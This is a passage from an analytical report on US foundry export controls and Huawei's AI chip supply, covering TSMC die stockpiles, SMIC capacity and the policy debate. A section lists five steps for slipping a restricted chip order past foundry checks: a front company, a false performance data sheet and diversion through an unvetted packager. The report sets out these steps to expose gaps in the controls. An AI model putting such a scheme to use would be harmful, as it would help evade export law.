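Packaging losses raise that number. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate from CSIS's industry sources that only about 75 per cent of 910Cs survive packaging. At that rate, Huawei would have used about 2.4 million dies in two years. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got 2.9 million from TSMC, so those dies could have covered nearly everything it shipped. The real share was somewhat lower, because Patel and colleagues include processors with SMIC dies in their totals.

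The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) also says that most of the 800,000 processors Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used TSMC wafers, but it gives no die count of its own. An article by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, cites a much lower figure for 2024: 200,000 910Bs. If that is right, Huawei had about 300,000 more dies left for later years.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. The American Enterprise Institute described the stock as running out in April 2026, and a later report by Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses up the rest during the year. These are all estimates, and there is no public count of what Huawei has left.

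Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026. It bases this estimate on how much memory Huawei can get, since memory now limits production more than logic dies do.

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
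| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only the 910C can use the old TSMC dies, because the 950 has a new, smaller die. The 910Cs would need at least 860,000 dies, about as many as would be left of the 2.9 million if packaging losses had been small. If losses were closer to CSIS's figure, SMIC must have made some of the 910C dies too.

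The 910C accounts for 29 per cent of the units but nearly two-fifths of the computing power, because it counts as about 0.8 of an Nvidia H100 under Epoch AI's method, while the 950 counts as about half of one. So a large part of Huawei's output in 2026 may still depend on orders that TSMC filled before the foundry rule existed.

SemiAnalysis was much more pessimistic about 2026, expecting Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM, and the two forecasts differ mainly over the 950PR. Patel and colleagues thought slower memory was unsuitable for the leading AI models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads a prompt, where memory speed matters less.

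### How much SMIC makes

Estimates of SMIC's output for Huawei differ partly because analysts count dies of different sizes. According to 3DTested, a hardware site, JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 dies in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, counted at 700 square millimetres per die. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei was aiming for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. That target could include TSMC dies already in stock, which would explain much of the gap.

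Epoch AI's forecast implies more silicon than JP Morgan's. It forecasts 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Together they use as much silicon as 1.2 million of the larger dies in JP Morgan's forecast.

SMIC has enough capacity for either figure. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that it can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If each wafer yields only 16 good dies, as a CSIS source estimated for the older Ascend die, a million dies would take about 5,200 wafers a month, or 9 per cent of that capacity. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* says Huawei has secured 43 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026, but SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors.

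The American Enterprise Institute estimates a much higher upper limit by counting lithography machines. It estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 suitable machines from the Dutch maker ASML in 2024, enough for several million 7-nanometre wafers. SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC is only 720,000 wafers a year. The machine count is a poor guide to actual output, because many of the machines probably make older chips and a factory also needs other equipment.

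SMIC's bigger problem is yield, the share of dies that work. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) judged that SMIC's newest process, N+3, was good enough for phone chips but not for large data-centre chips. But Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the Ascend 950's dies on N+3. Both could be right, because Huawei cut the die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. If 20 per cent of the larger dies worked, about 38 per cent of the smaller ones would work at the same defect rate. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also discusses using smaller dies with advanced packaging to make up for China's older processes.

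Supply is still short. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand.

The foundry checks have therefore deprived Huawei of a better and cheaper source of dies, but they are probably not the tightest limit on its output in 2026. More TSMC dies would not help Huawei finish processors for which it has no HBM, though they could help with designs like the 950PR, which needs none. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC.

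### Where other Chinese designers went

When the Commerce Department's letter stopped some of TSMC's shipments in November 2024, Asia Times listed the Chinese AI and graphics chip designers that used the foundry. They included Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Enflame, MetaX and Iluvatar, and car chip companies such as Horizon Robotics and Black Sesame. Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads had used TSMC until BIS put them on the Entity List.

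Cambricon is the clearest example of a chip designer moving to SMIC. JP Morgan expected it to get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025 and more than ten times as many in 2026. TMTPost puts Cambricon's share of SMIC's advanced capacity at 11 per cent and says that 15 Chinese AI chip companies are competing for the same production lines. A start-up without Huawei's political influence could easily be among the last to get capacity.

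Samsung was another option. Kunlunxin and ByteDance were among its customers until it suspended some shipments in November 2026.

Some Chinese designers weakened their chips so that TSMC could keep making them. Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX and Enflame had submitted less powerful designs in late 2023 to comply with US rules. Until November 2026, the limit on transistors per package gave Chinese designers another reason to make smaller chips. They can still use TSMC's older processes, but an AI chip made that way would be slow and use a lot of power.

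Patel and colleagues point out that SMIC could give more capacity to AI chips because TSMC made phone processors for Xiaomi and Oppo. If BIS is slow to license phone processors under the November 2026 rule, the companies that design them may turn to SMIC and compete with Huawei and Cambricon for wafers. Restricting harmless phone chips could therefore reduce China's output of AI chips, although BIS has not given this as a reason for the rule.

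### How an order could still get through

A Chinese company that wanted to repeat Sophgo's order could try the following:

1. It sets up a chip designer in Tokyo and hides its ownership behind a Japanese nominee.
2. The designer agrees to the required disclosures and becomes authorized.
3. It gives TSMC a data sheet with a false, low TPP.
4. TSMC accepts the data sheet and sends bare dies to a packaging firm that BIS has not vetted.
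5. The dies go on to China, where another company adds memory.

**Hidden owners.** The foundry's vetting form and the test of the ultimate parent are meant to stop the first two steps. From January 2027 the designer must also have applied for BIS approval, so US agencies will have a chance to examine the designer. TSMC has extended its checks to major shareholders and intermediaries, but no foundry has publicly reported catching a front company since January 2025. Foundries have little reason to announce such cases, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of how often they happen.

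Huawei may still be getting server processors and network switch chips from TSMC through shell companies, as Patel and colleagues believe. The foundry rule is less able to catch these chips than AI chips, because the front company might not need to lie about performance. A server processor can have a TPP far below 1,600, so an authorized designer's accurate data sheet would overcome the presumption. The sale would still be illegal if the chip was for Huawei, but the foundry would have to discover that from the customer's ownership, payments or deliveries. Such orders also help Huawei make AI chips, since every server processor made at TSMC leaves more of SMIC's capacity for them.

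The presumption is meant to close the bare-die gap, and there is good evidence that TSMC applied it. TSMC insisted on approved packaging firms. According to the CSIS article by Lin and Harithas, it also halted orders that those firms were going to package at plants in China, which the rule does not require.

The check does not help if the foundry accepts a false data sheet from an authorized designer, because the dies can then go to any packaging firm. It may not help in countries such as the Philippines either, now that the worldwide licence requirement appears to have ended.

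BIS tries to prevent false specifications by accepting data sheets only from designers it has vetted or whose location it trusts. It has not published a case against a designer for a false data sheet under the 2025 rule, and it does not publish the foundries' quarterly reports. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone compares the declared figures with finished chips.

A customer could also misstate what a package is for. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied non-functional chips with HBM to China, though they believe this trade has stopped. The buyer would want only the HBM, so the logic die could be tiny, and the package would easily pass the transistor test, which does not count memory. The evidence is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates the volume from jumps in the two companies' revenue and calls its own figure highly speculative. The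 allegation still gives TSMC a good reason to bar HBM from Chinese customers' chips on older processes, as its November 2026 guidance reportedly does.

A Chinese designer can avoid all these checks by having SMIC make its chips. US law can formally apply to those chips, but BIS has no practical way to make SMIC vet Huawei. A plant without any relevant American technology or equipment would be outside that law, and Huawei is working towards its own supply of machines and factories. Patel and colleagues say Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022.

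Here BIS has to rely on controls on machines, software and spare parts. In December 2024 it added controls on tools and software that help older lithography machines make advanced chips, and in 2026 it fined Applied Materials for sales to SMIC. The American Enterprise Institute wants the United States and its allies to stop ASML from servicing such machines in China. A servicing ban might do more to limit Huawei than adding another question to TSMC's vetting form, but it depends on the Dutch government.

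### What the design files could reveal

TechInsights exposed the Sophgo diversion by buying a Huawei product and examining the die. The public record does not show that TSMC found it first. TechInsights could identify TSMC as the manufacturer but had no list of its customers. TSMC had the customer's name and the complete layout, but to detect the diversion it also needed to know what Huawei was selling.

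The layout might still have been enough to identify the die as a restricted AI chip and stop the order. The Ascend die's TPP is about 6,250, judging by the speed of Huawei's later systems. Under the rules that applied from November 2023, Sophgo would have had to declare a TPP below about 2,130, a third of the real figure, to keep a data-centre die of that size outside both AI chip entries. It could have claimed a very low clock speed or said it would switch off most of the computing blocks. Either claim should have made an engineer ask why a customer would pay for so much silicon and use so little of it.

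Layout analysis is much less useful near the threshold, where a small difference in clock speed can decide whether a chip is restricted, so someone would have to test a sample.

The files also do not show who will use the chip. TSMC could compare each new layout with the Ascend design it now knows about, and it would probably catch a close copy. But it has no reference for a new Huawei design that SMIC manufactures. Suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks could help, because they know who licensed each block. Such blocks make up more than half of many complex chips, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025). If a small company in Tokyo ordered a die with an HBM interface it had never licensed, the foundry would have good reason to investigate.

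BIS could also pay for regular teardowns of Chinese AI processors and ask foundries to compare the results with their files. The Ascend 950 would be a particularly good test because it went into mass production in early 2026 with a new die that cannot have come from the Sophgo stock. If that die turned out to be made by TSMC, another order must have got through.

### The argument over private gatekeepers

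The best argument for giving foundries this job is that they are few and already have much of the information. BIS would otherwise need its own staff to follow thousands of chip designs, while TSMC handles the layouts and orders as part of its normal work.

But BIS still has to use what they send, and Lin and Harithas doubt that it has the capacity to enforce the rule. If nobody reads the quarterly reports, they might still deter customers who fear being caught, but they would not expose those who evade the rule anyway.

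The foundries' financial interests are a more basic problem. Samsung's memory business, which faces similar incentives, had struggled to sell its HBM for Western AI chips, according to Patel and colleagues. After BIS announced controls on HBM in December 2024, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month before companies had to comply. Patel and colleagues do not suggest that those shipments were illegal, but a company trying to support the purpose of the controls would not have rushed them out. TSMC has less reason to take doubtful orders while its factories are full.

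Foundries can also hold back harmless chips, as Lin and Harithas warn. Asia Times reported that after the November 2024 letter, Chinese designers expected to need licences even for AI chips that complied with US rules. A company can appeal if BIS refuses it a licence, but has no such right if TSMC turns it away as too risky. BIS could reduce this problem by requiring foundries to report which orders they refuse and why. BIS would then also learn about suspicious customers who might try Samsung next.

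The most far-reaching objection is that refusals encourage China to replace foreign suppliers. Reinsch and Junusova make this argument about chip design software. They say that the three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, saw their combined share of the Chinese market fall from around 90 per cent to about 70 per cent over roughly six years to 2025, though they also give a figure of 80 per cent. Restrictions have cut some Chinese customers off from updates and support, which gives them a strong reason to try local tools.

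The same mechanism could work for foundries. Design software has to match the manufacturing process, so a designer that moves from TSMC to SMIC also gives Chinese toolmakers more experience with SMIC's process. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Asia Times, thought it natural for Chinese designers to prefer TSMC, but welcomed its 2024 refusals because he expected Chinese foundries to get the orders it rejected.

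Some of Reinsch and Junusova's own figures weaken their argument. Chinese design-software companies raised their share of the home market from about 6 per cent in 2018 to 11.5 per cent in 2020, before the United States restricted the most advanced design software in August 2022. By the end of 2022 their share was only 12.5 per cent. Reinsch and Junusova also report that experts think China is unlikely to develop leading tools for at least another decade. CSIS's summary of their report ranks weak enforcement and a shortage of engineers above the loss of Chinese customers as threats to US economic security. The report received funding from Applied Materials and other companies and groups in the chip equipment and design-tool industry, which have an interest in selling to China.

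Patel and colleagues reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the export controls and will keep building it whether or not foreign companies sell to China. This is convincing for Huawei and the Chinese government, which would want SMIC to succeed in any case, but less so for private designers such as MetaX and Enflame, which were willing to weaken their chips to stay with TSMC. When TSMC refuses them, SMIC gains customers it probably would not have won on quality.

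The Council on Foreign Relations sees an advantage in forcing Chinese companies to make their AI chips at home, because China's chip production is limited in both quality and quantity. In June 2026, CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* put Chinese logic manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC. Lin and Harithas call export controls "speed bumps" that can give the United States time to extend its lead.

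When a foundry refuses to make powerful AI chips, the delay to Chinese AI probably justifies the extra business for SMIC. The case for refusing television and car chips is much weaker, because that also sends business to SMIC but does little to slow Chinese AI, except that the orders take up some of SMIC's capacity.
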